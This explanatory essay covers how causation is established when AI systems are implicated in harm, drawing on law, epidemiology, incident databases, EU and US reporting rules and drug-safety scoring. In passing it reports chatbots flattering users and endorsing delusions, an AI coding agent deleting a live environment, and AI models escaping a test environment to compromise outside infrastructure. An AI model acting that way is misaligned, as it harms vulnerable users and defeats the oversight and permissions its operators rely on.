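# Establishing whether an AI system caused a harm when interested parties contest it

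## What it means to say that an AI system caused a harm

Causal attribution means finding out whether one thing caused another. When someone is harmed and an AI system was involved, courts, regulators, doctors, insurers and safety investigators need to know whether the system caused the harm or was merely present. The company that built the system, the business that deployed it, the injured person and their lawyers often give different answers, and each has something to gain from their own. Epidemiology, drug safety, climate science and injury law all have methods for such disputes that people investigating AI harms can borrow.

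A hypothetical man of 31 had a psychotic episode at 24, in which he lost touch with reality, and recovered. He sleeps badly and smokes cannabis several evenings a week. He starts talking to a general-purpose chatbot for about four hours a day, mostly at night, and continues for ten weeks. In the sixth week, the developer replaces the chatbot's model with a newer version. In the ninth, he types that his neighbours are signalling to each other about him, and the chatbot replies that this is a real pattern few people would notice. At the end of the tenth week, his sister takes him to hospital, where doctors find fixed delusions and admit him.

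His sister asks whether the chatbot caused this. Nobody can answer her until she says which part of the chatbot she suspects, which harm she means, and what alternative she is comparing the chatbot with.

### The suspected cause and the harm

"The chatbot" might mean the whole product, because he could not have used it if nobody had put it on the market. It might mean a design feature, such as sycophancy (the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users) or the lack of any check on a four-hour session in the middle of the night. It might also mean the model version that arrived in week six, or the single reply in week nine. Different evidence bears on each. If the sister finds text messages from week five in which he is already talking about the neighbours, then neither the new version nor the week-nine reply can have started the delusion, though either may have deepened it.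 The product and its sycophancy could still have started it.

Real claimants choose among these candidates too. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a 2026 lawsuit in which a man with bipolar disorder blames a lack of safeguards, which is a claim about design. The suit in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* is about ChatGPT's outputs, specifically the treatment advice it gave.

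Broad causes are easier to establish than narrow ones. Shavell (2024), in *An Alternative to the Basic Causal Requirement for Liability*, gives the example of a speeding driver. Under the usual negligence rule, the injured person must show that the accident would not have happened if the driver had kept to the speed limit, which can be hard. It is usually much easier to show that the accident would not have happened if the driver had not been driving at all. Shavell would accept the easier proof, because requiring the harder one can get in the way of discouraging negligence. In the invented man's case, it is just as easy to show that there would have been no week-nine reply without the chatbot, but that is nearly worthless as a finding about what was wrong with the chatbot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* illustrates the problem with timber in Scotland and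 oxygen in the air over England, which were probably both necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada but which nobody wants to call causes of it.

An investigation also needs to specify which harm it is assessing, because the evidence that an AI system contributed can be stronger for one harm than for another in the same case. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a London patient in his 30s with no psychiatric history. He took psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, slept about five hours over the next six nights, and talked at length with ChatGPT, which produced lines such as "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." The conversation in his transcript began after he had taken the drugs. Shah and Morrin call any contribution by the chatbot to his condition "speculative"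 and think the drugs are the more likely cause. But he also refused an antipsychotic in the emergency department and named the chatbot's advice as an influence on that decision, and the transcript contains replies that discouraged taking it. The evidence that the chatbot contributed is therefore much stronger for the refusal than for the mania.

### The baseline

A counterfactual is what would have happened if the suspected cause had been absent or different, with the rest of the situation held fixed. *DAG-informed regression modelling, agent-based modelling and microsimulation modelling* explains the idea with a driver, Alison, who turns left at a fork, arrives late for work and wishes she had gone right. She can never check whether going right would have been better, because she cannot take both roads on the same morning. Every causal claim about a single event has the same limitation,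 because the counterfactual cannot be observed.

"Absent or different" also doesn't specify what would have happened instead. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a defendant destroys a ship's life preserver, and a sailor later drowns for want of one. The act could be compared with a case in which the life preserver is intact, or with one in which heavy seas had already destroyed it. The specific alternative is called the baseline, and somebody has to choose it. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) defines harm mathematically, but anyone applying the definition must supply the baseline as a default action or policy, along with a causal model of the situation and a measure of how good or bad each outcome is. The paper gives no general method for picking the default, which need not be "do nothing".

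In the hypothetical man's case, the choice changes the numbers. A risk ratio is the probability of the harm with the exposure divided by its probability without it. Suppose that among 10,000 men with his history who used this chatbot as heavily as he did, 30 were hospitalized with delusions within ten weeks. All figures in this example are invented.

| Baseline | Admissions per 10,000 | Risk ratio for the actual chatbot |
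|---|---|---|
| A safer chatbot, used as heavily | 24 | 1.25 |
| A search engine, used for the same questions | 20 | 1.5 |
| No chatbot | 15 | 2 |
| A friend who listens and urges him to see a doctor | 10 | 3 |

Every row describes the same man and the same chatbot. A developer who quotes 1.25 and a claimant who quotes 3 could both be reporting honestly.

A search engine is a serious baseline for comparison, because people in a first psychotic episode often take their delusional ideas to search engines, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, and chatbots can replace search engines for this. A safer chatbot is another baseline. Shah and Morrin's patient put the same prompt into a different language model and got a reply suggesting that he speak to a doctor, so a safer reply was possible to at least one prompt. It is unclear whether such a reply would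 have helped him, since by his own account he was ignoring the advice of his family, friends and doctors at the time.

The baseline should also fit the suspected cause. For a design feature, it is the same chatbot without the feature. For a model version, it is the previous version, and for a single reply, it is a different reply at the same point in the conversation. Only when the suspected cause is the product's existence is the baseline a world without the chatbot. That comparison is the vaguest, because someone has to say what the man would have done with four free hours a night. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who explains that drug A versus drug B is an easier contrast because one can imagine the rest of the universe staying as it is. A claimant who alleges a missing safeguard uses the wrong baseline by comparing users with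 people who never used a chatbot, as does a developer who responds by comparing the chatbot with search engines.

Sometimes the parties agree on all the facts and still disagree about the baseline. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) describes a hospital whose AI system is better than humans overall at finding tumours but overlooks one patient's operable tumour. Both sides may accept that the patient would probably have lived if a human had made the diagnosis. The hospital can still argue that using the system is the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with what could have happened under that policy. This disagreement is about what the hospital owed the patient, so more data would not settle it.

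### But-for causes, and where the test fails

A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the but-for test is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal and injury law. Applying it to the invented man means judging whether he would still have ended up in hospital without the chatbot, but with the cannabis, the poor sleep and the earlier episode.

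A harm can have many but-for causes. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user's vulnerabilities interact with chatbot traits such as sycophancy to produce delusional thinking. This mechanism is provisional, but if it is right, the man's history and the chatbot may each have been necessary, and evidence that one contributed does not show that the other did not. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) counts anything that was *a* cause as causally responsible and sets aside which cause mattered most. Similarly, the law holds a defendant liable for injuring someone with an unusually thin skull, even if a sturdier person would have escaped injury.

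The but-for test fails when another cause would have produced the same harm anyway. In overdetermination, two causes operate together and either would have been enough alone. Suppose a lender rejects every applicant whom either of two AI systems flags for fraud, and both wrongly flag the same woman. If only one system had made the error, the lender would still have rejected her. Neither error is a but-for cause, so the test leads to the absurd conclusion that neither caused the rejection.

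In preemption, one cause produces the harm before another can. For example, an AI coding agent deletes a customer database at 2:00 a.m. Another agent, working from the same mistaken instruction, tries to delete it at 2:05 and finds nothing there. The first agent plainly destroyed the database. But if it hadn't, the second agent would have done so five minutes later, so under the but-for test neither agent caused the loss. Courts have several ways to handle such cases. One is the substantial-factor test, which requires only that the conduct contributed to the harm in more than a trivial way.

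This affects the chatbot developer's most likely reply, that the man would have relapsed anyway. That reply is a complete answer if the chatbot contributed nothing, but it is much weaker if the chatbot triggered a relapse in June that cannabis and lost sleep would otherwise have triggered in September.

### Whether it can, and whether it did

General causation is whether a kind of exposure can cause a kind of harm, and specific causation is whether it did so in a particular case. The *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), written for American judges, explains that epidemiology addresses general causation. Suppose a man claims that heavy chatbot use caused his delusions. If such use can never cause psychosis, his claim fails. If it can, he still has to show that it caused his delusions.

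Single cases are poor evidence on the general question. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* describes a 30-year-old software developer who had her first psychotic episode with no psychiatric history and no substance misuse. Those were two of the rival explanations in the invented man's case, so hers is more suggestive. But people had first psychotic episodes long before chatbots existed, and several stresses had built up before hers.

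Comparisons between groups can mislead because of confounders, which are factors that influence both the exposure and the harm and so can make them appear causally linked. For the invented man, the obvious candidate is the early stage of the relapse itself. Someone becoming ill may sleep less, avoid friends and have urgent ideas to talk through at night, and so use a chatbot more. Heavy users would then have higher rates of psychosis than other people even if chatbots were harmless.

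Sleep is harder to classify. If the man started using the chatbot because he was lying awake, poor sleep is a confounder, and a researcher should adjust for it. But *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* suggests that the constant availability of chatbots may itself disturb sleep. If so, lost sleep is part of how the chatbot harmed him, and adjusting for it would hide some of the effect. Poor sleep could lead the same man to use the chatbot one week and result from using it the next.

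### Fault, moral responsibility and authorship

Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary but not sufficient for both legal liability and moral responsibility. Negligence also requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and a harm within its scope. Moral responsibility also requires that the actor could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. An AI system can cause a harm, but on their account it cannot be liable or morally responsible for it, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. In the invented man's case, the developer might have caused his relapse without being at fault, if no one could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer might also have been reckless in shipping a product that had nothing to do with his relapse.

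People often confuse causing a harm with being to blame for it. NHS England advises investigators of patient-safety incidents not to use the word "cause" because of its association with blame. Blame is also a bad guide to causes. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver was held criminally liable. She was the person closest to the crash and had been negligent, but investigators had also documented engineering failures.

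Authorship is the narrower question of which system produced a given output, and answering it does not establish that the output made anyone ill. Hoffmann (2025) points out in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that outside observers generally cannot tell which model underlies a system involved in a harm. The deployer (the organisation that offers the system to users) may have built on another company's model. The invented man's sister may have a screenshot of the week-nine reply and still not know which version produced it or what instructions shaped it. Shah and Morrin had a transcript from their patient and still could not rule out that he had elicited the flattery in a separate chat.

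### Who gains from which answer

In December 2025, an Amazon cloud service failed after engineers let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, make changes to a live system. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon called it user error, saying that access controls were misconfigured and that the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or manual action. *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributed the outage to an AI malfunction.

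If the reported facts are right, both accounts describe a but-for cause. Kiro could not have deleted the environment without the excessive permissions, and the permissions would have done no damage if Kiro had not deleted it. Amazon's argument compares Kiro with an engineer or an ordinary tool that had the same access. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because it depends on whether an engineer *would* have deleted the environment, and Amazon says only that the same issue *could* have occurred. GeekWire notes that Amazon has a commercial interest, since it sells such agents to its cloud customers.

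Developers usually gain when the harm is attributed to the user, the deployer or an existing illness. Deployers can gain from blaming the system or from minimizing its role. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, warn that institutions may deflect blame by suggesting that the algorithm made the decision, which hides the people who chose the data, the design and the use. A hospital or bank that bought its system from another company has a motive to do this. In their leading example, however, the deployer has an interest in minimizing the algorithm's role. Families of dead patients allege that UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, let an algorithm called nH Predict deny necessary care, and the company maintains that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

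Users may also gain by blaming AI. A doctor who followed a bad recommendation is better off if the recommendation was the cause, and the invented man may find it easier to blame a dangerous product than his cannabis use. He also has a financial motive, because he can sue a developer but would have no one to sue if insomnia were the cause. Campaigners gain support when the system is found responsible, and some of them are lawyers in the cases. Tech Justice Law (2026), for example, announced three new suits against OpenAI in one October press release. OpenAI responded to the man with bipolar disorder by saying that its models encourage users to seek real-world help, according to Dunya News' *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness* (2026).

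Liability insurers normally share the interest of the company they cover, because they pay when it is liable. But if the policy excludes harms caused by AI, the insurer gains from a finding that the AI caused the harm, and the company gains from a finding that a human did. Regulators can also have an interest in the outcome. A regulator that allowed the system onto the market has a reason to prefer misuse as the explanation, while one seeking new powers has a reason to prefer a finding that the system caused the harm.

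## What AI incident reports record about causes

An incident report states that an AI system was involved in a harm or near-harm. It is often the first public record of a dispute like the invented man's, and journalists and legislators cite the number of reports as a sign of how dangerous AI is becoming. Some reports include a finding about cause, but most contain only an allegation.

### A report's path through the AI Incident Database

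The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harms and near-harms involving AI, and anyone can submit a source to it. Suppose a local newspaper interviews the invented man's sister and a reader submits the article. The reader enters the article's address, author, dates and full text on a form, and chooses whether to classify it as an event that has happened or a hazard that might lead to one.

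An editor then decides whether the article justifies an entry. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, and a harm or near-harm beyond ordinary inconvenience. The system must also be "implicated", meaning it played an important role in the chain of events, though it need not be the only or main cause. Editors apply a practical but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the system.

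The invented man's sister and the developer disagree about exactly that, and the editor has only a newspaper article as evidence. At least one source has to support the essential event, but nobody has to produce chat logs, medical records or an expert's opinion. In practice, the but-for test filters out stories in which AI is incidental. For example, editors leave out a leak of employee data from a company's AI programme if ordinary faulty access controls caused it. Atherton and McGregor state that an entry's title is "not a finding of legal liability or technical causation".

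Atherton and McGregor also tell editors to prefer primary documents, such as regulators' notices, court filings and company disclosures, to news articles, and to use a firsthand social media post only when there is no other direct evidence. This ranking is sensible for establishing that something happened but less helpful for establishing the cause, because a court filing may be a complaint that the claimant's lawyers wrote to win the case, and a company disclosure is slanted in the company's favor. They ask editors to consider each source's independence and to write "allegedly" or "reportedly" where a lawsuit is pending. The wrongdoing remains "alleged" if the parties settle without an admission.

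The finished entry has a title, a description of about 500 characters, and four main fields: the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed parties and the implicated systems. Editors list a named product under both its own name and a broader class, so ChatGPT would also appear under chatbots and large language models. Editors must not guess the developer if the source does not name it.

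For the invented man, the entry might state that a chatbot reportedly reinforced his delusions before he went into hospital. None of the four fields is meant for rival causes, so any mention of his cannabis use, lost sleep and earlier episode would have to fit within the same 500 characters. The entry would probably not record that the model was replaced in week six. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that a product can change substantially while keeping its name.

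### What the annual counts measure

Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, used the database to count 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 per cent. Some of the increase may reflect more harm, but more people were also using AI, more journalists were writing about it, and more readers knew they could submit reports to the database.

The entries are a skewed sample of AI incidents. Atherton and McGregor expect them to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to under-represent harms inside private organisations. Harm to a man whose family never speaks to a reporter or a lawyer will probably not be recorded.

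Editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. The same difficulty arises with popular language models, because a small chance of error can affect thousands of people in much the same way. An influence campaign can have one entry, and one of its fake videos can have another.

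Even a perfect count of entries would lack the number of users, conversations or miles needed to turn it into a rate. If one chatbot had 40 entries and 400 million users, and another had 10 entries and 20 million users, the second would have a quarter of the entries but five times as many per user. These rates would still measure only publicised allegations.

### The OECD's definition and its monitor

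The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a definition that sounds more demanding. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to people, rights, property, communities or the environment, or to the disruption of critical infrastructure. An event that could have caused harm but did not is a "hazard". If a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a fraudster who has cloned a relative's voice, the AI Incident Database would accept the event as a near-harm incident, but the OECD's definition would make it a hazard.

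The definition treats causation as a fact, but the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor has no better access to the facts than the AI Incident Database, because both rely on news reports. Software does most of the monitor's sorting. The monitor lists the Amazon outage, whereas the database's editors would by default exclude an outage unless someone had documented a serious consequence, such as a material financial loss. So one collection can include an incident that the other leaves out, even when both rely on the same article.

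### A legal duty that depends on cause

Both collections depend on what becomes public. A legal duty to report can cover events that only the company knows about, but the law must specify what triggers it. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the trigger is a judgement about cause. The provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, must report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link".

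The deadline for reporting a serious incident is 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of it. The deadline is 10 days for a death, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship. It is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a breach of EU law that harms people across several member states. A provider that has not finished its inquiries can file an incomplete report and complete it later.

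The 15-day limit can still depend on what the provider thinks about cause, because the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the listed harms. A provider that thinks its system had nothing to do with a death can argue that it never became aware of a serious incident, so the 15 days never began.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines an incident or malfunction as causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. This wording affects the argument that the invented man would have relapsed anyway. A relapse in June is arguably a different harm in its concrete form from one in September, so a chatbot that only made him relapse earlier would still count as a cause.

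The draft is less clear about how sure the provider must be. It extends the test to cases where the harm was "reasonably likely respectively more probable" not to have occurred, which combines two different standards. A provider that sees a one-in-three chance that its system caused an injury might have to report it if the standard is reasonable likelihood, but would not if the standard is more probable than not.

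Indirect causal links also count. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly, a doctor relies on the analysis and makes a wrong diagnosis, and the patient is harmed. In another, a credit-scoring system wrongly flags someone as unreliable and a lender refuses the loan. A human made the final decision in both cases, but that does not excuse the provider from reporting the incident.

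These examples explain the causal test well, but neither would necessarily lead to a report under Article 73. Software that reads medical images is often a medical device, and for such devices Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, so a misdiagnosis would normally fall under the medical device rules. A refused loan is not in itself one of the listed harms. It could qualify as an infringement of fundamental rights, but the Commission wants reports only of significant, large-scale infringements, such as a scoring system that rejects all applicants from certain neighbourhoods.

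The draft also limits causation in a way that providers are likely to rely on. It says causation should count only where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and where the incident is not due to "wrong, unexpected use" or unexpected user errors. The provider is the first to decide what was unexpected. The AI Incident Database has no such limit, and its editors accept cases of deliberate misuse, such as fraud using a fake video, even if the software worked as its makers intended.

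### Whether the European rule is in force

The Commission was supposed to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025. It published the draft that September and took comments until 7 November. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which appeared after the EU amended the Act in July 2026, reports that the final guidance "has not yet been published". The readings above are therefore provisional.

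The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act to postpone three sections, which cover the classification of systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and their providers' obligations. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter and is not on the postponed list, so it appears to have applied since the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026.

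The Article 73 duty can have little practical effect yet, because it covers high-risk systems and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until the later dates. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when those rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool on sale today may therefore never come under Article 73 if its provider does not significantly change the design.

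The invented man's case probably falls outside Article 73 for another reason, which is that a general-purpose chatbot is not ordinarily a high-risk system. His hospital admission would count as serious harm under the Commission's draft, which lists both hospitalisation and serious psychological disease. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that such a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That gives providers one less reason not to report, although a claimant's lawyer would still want to see the report.

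Companies have used this channel. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. In November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

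### California and New York

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

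Most of California's reporting triggers require that an incident caused harm. They cover tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars of damage. The remaining trigger, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's list but gives developers 72 hours to report.

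One man's psychotic relapse fits none of these categories. Legislators wrote both laws with disasters in mind, and a chatbot that made a thousand users ill one at a time might never trigger a report. The California law also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, which is useful in contested cases because the developer is not the only one who decides whether the state hears of an incident.

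### A duty that depends on timing

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated driving or driver-assistance system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The requirement, set by a standing general order first issued in 2021, applies whether or not the system contributed to the crash. For example, if a drunk driver runs into the back of a driverless taxi waiting at a red light, the taxi's operator may well have to report it.

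The order covers the 30 seconds before a crash because a system can hand back control just before a collision. In 2022, NHTSA examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using the company's Autopilot system hit stationary emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. If the order had covered only systems engaged at the moment of impact, a manufacturer could have truthfully left such crashes out.

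A company can do little to dispute whether this trigger was met, because the car's data normally show whether the system was on. The regulator can prove a failure to report without proving what caused the crash. Under Article 73, an authority that suspects a provider of hiding an incident has to show that a causal link was at least reasonably likely, and the provider holds most of the evidence.

Requiring reports whether or not the AI system caused the harm produces many irrelevant reports. The number is manageable for cars, because crashes are fairly rare and last seconds, but it could be overwhelming for chatbots. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 million people in a country use a chatbot every day and that one in 1,000 of them is admitted to hospital with psychosis each year for unrelated reasons. A rule that required a report of every admission within a day of chatbot use would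 produce 50,000 reports a year even if chatbots were harmless. The Commission raises the same concern in its draft, which limits reports of rights infringements because authorities could otherwise receive a flow of information that requires no action from them.

Timing is also a poor guide to cause when a harm develops slowly. The man in the invented case became ill over weeks, and looking at any particular period before his admission would not separate the chatbot's influence from that of cannabis or lost sleep. The chatbot's developer might not even know that he was in hospital, whereas many cars transmit data after a crash.

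The better trigger therefore depends on the harm. A timing rule works where the harm is sudden, the system records its own use and the company soon learns of the event. Where any of these conditions is missing, a causal rule keeps the number of reports manageable, but an interested party chooses which ones to make. A possible compromise for chatbots is to require developers to report any listed harm that a user, relative or doctor tells them about. Developers would not have to judge the cause, and there would be no more reports than complaints. But campaigners and law firms could inflate the number of complaints, and cases where families never complained would still be missing. There is little research to settle the choice. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found many proposals with conflicting designs and goals, and no comprehensive earlier analysis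 of when each design is appropriate.

### What happens after the report

Under NHTSA's order, the reporting company still has some influence over the record. It writes the account of the crash and can ask the agency to withhold that account from the public as confidential business information. The public data also can't be used on their own to calculate crash rates, because the order does not require companies to report how many miles their systems drove. A manufacturer whose cars transmit more data will learn of more crashes and report more, so it may look more dangerous than a competitor that knows less.

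Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate the incident, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures of its own. The main protection for later investigators is that the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect an evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft lists software updates, configuration changes and modified log files as examples of what to look for. This rule could constrain a chatbot developer, because developers often update their models, and a routine update could remove the version the man was using.

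Few public reports of AI incidents receive a finding about cause. Paeth and colleagues describe a scheme for classifying the technical causes of incidents in the AI Incident Database. The scheme separates known causes from likely ones, and in 2024 it covered 188 of the database's more than 750 incidents. The analysts worked from incomplete public accounts and considered some uncertainty about cause unavoidable. Reports of vehicle crashes often contained no technical details that would distinguish one crash from another.

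## How drug safety judges a single suspicious case

Drug regulators receive reports much like the one about the invented man. Someone took a drug and fell ill, and a doctor, patient or relative suspects a connection. Regulators can rarely experiment on the patient, so they grade how strongly the report points to the drug. The two common methods are a scored questionnaire and a set of verbal categories.

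### The Naranjo questionnaire

*A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981) contains ten questions that an assessor answers with "yes", "no" or "don't know". "Don't know" always scores zero. A total of 9 or more makes the reaction "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

To score the invented man's case, suppose that the hospital took away his phone, gave him an antipsychotic and kept him off cannabis. His delusions faded over three weeks, and he has not used the chatbot since.

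| Question | Yes | No | The invented man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do conclusive earlier reports of this reaction exist? | +1 | 0 | No: 0 |
| 2. Did the harm appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | Yes: +2 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took an antidote? | +1 | 0 | Yes: +1 |
| 4. Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | Not tried: 0 |
| 5. Could other causes have produced it on their own? | −1 | +2 | Yes: −1 |
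| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Not tried: 0 |
| 7. Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 | No such test: 0 |
| 8. Was it worse at a higher dose, or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | Don't know: 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | No: 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the harm? | +1 | 0 | Yes: +1 |

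He scores 3, which is "possible".

Some of the questions work as well for a chatbot as for a drug. The timing question may work better, because a chat log records every exposure to the minute, while patients forget when they took a pill. But the answer depends on whether the suspected cause is the whole product or one model version. If he was already texting about his neighbours in week five, the product still scores +2, but the model version introduced in week six scores −1.

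The question about blood levels can't be applied to a chatbot, because a conversation leaves nothing in the body to measure and nobody knows what amount of use would be toxic. The best substitute for dose is the usage log, which can show hours per day and how many replies endorsed a delusion. The number of endorsements matters more, since four hours of recipes is a different exposure from four hours of agreement with a delusion about the neighbours. Both measures are harder to interpret than a drug dose because a doctor usually sets the dose, while chatbot users choose how much to use. If use and symptoms rise together, the illness could also be driving the use.

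The nearest equivalent to a placebo is a less agreeable model, because no chatbot is inert. Developers sometimes give users such a model by accident when they replace an old version.

An interested assessor could change the score considerably. The man's lawyer could treat published cases as conclusive, and argue that cannabis and poor sleep could not have caused the relapse on their own because he had lived with both for years. Those answers would bring the total to 7, "probable". The developer could lower the total to 1 by arguing that the antipsychotic may explain his recovery and that a psychiatrist's opinion is not objective evidence. To reach "doubtful", the developer would also have to show that the delusions began before he first used the chatbot.

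The answer to the question about other causes also changes the score most in practice. Hariri (2026), in *Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia*, describes a 27-year-old soldier who developed delusions while taking cycloserine, an antibiotic known to cause psychosis. The case scored 4, "possible", because other drugs in his treatment might have been responsible. Hariri notes that answering "no" to that question would have given 7, "probable". The paper's abstract gives the total as 5 and still calls it "possible", although 5 is "probable" on the scale.

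When a patient takes several drugs, Naranjo and colleagues advise scoring each one separately and treating the one with the highest score as the most likely cause. Cannabis would score 4 for the invented man, one more than the chatbot, only because earlier research links it to psychosis. A new product therefore starts with a one-point disadvantage against an old one on this scale. If the man had smoked cannabis for years without relapsing, no question on the scale would take that into account.

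### The WHO-UMC categories

The other method asks for an overall judgement. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which works with the World Health Organization on drug safety, developed it with national regulators. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The use of the WHO-UMC system for standardised case causality assessment* defines six categories:

- **Certain:** the timing is plausible, no disease or other drug can explain the event, and the patient's response to stopping the drug fits its known effects. The event must also be a specific, recognisable medical phenomenon, and it must return on re-exposure if the case is not already convincing.
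- **Probable:** the timing is reasonable, other causes are unlikely, and the response to stopping is clinically reasonable.
- **Possible:** the timing is reasonable, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event. Information about stopping may be missing.
- **Unlikely:** the timing makes a connection improbable, and other explanations are plausible.
- **Conditional:** the assessor needs more data or is still examining them.
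- **Unassessable:** the information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it or check it.

The invented man's case is "possible", because his earlier episode and his cannabis use could also explain the relapse. Probably no chatbot case could be "certain", because that rating requires a specific event. The centre's example is anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, immediately after a drug the patient has had before. Delusions have many causes and no physical signature, and the rules exclude such events from "certain" even if they return on re-exposure.

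The centre says that these grades cannot prove a connection, measure how much a drug contributed or give an accurate probability. "Probable" therefore doesn't mean a chance above 50 per cent, though a lawyer could easily present it that way.

### Stopping and resuming

Dechallenge means stopping the drug to see whether the harm fades, and rechallenge means giving it again to see whether the harm returns. Doctors can rarely justify a deliberate rechallenge, but patients sometimes go back to a chatbot on their own.

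Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) report such a case in *You're Not Crazy*. A 26-year-old woman had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit disorder, but no history of psychosis. She was taking a prescription stimulant and had not slept for 36 hours when she began using GPT-4o. She became convinced that her dead brother had left a digital version of himself for her to find. The chatbot warned her that it could not replace him, but it also told her "You're not crazy" and that she was "at the edge of something". Doctors admitted her hours later, paused the stimulant and gave her antipsychotics, and her delusions resolved within a week.

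After she went home, her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she resumed long conversations with ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep on a trip, she again believed she was in contact with her brother and went back to hospital.

On the Naranjo scale, a return of the harm on re-exposure scores two points. Here it is weak evidence, because the stimulant, the lost sleep and the absence of an antipsychotic could each explain the relapse. She was also now using a different model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. If the earlier model's flattery made her ill, a relapse with a less compliant model is a little like a reaction that returns on a placebo, which counts against the suspected cause. Pierre and colleagues accept that this episode supports a coincidental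 role for chatbots, but they still conclude from the chat logs that ChatGPT helped to form her delusions the first time.

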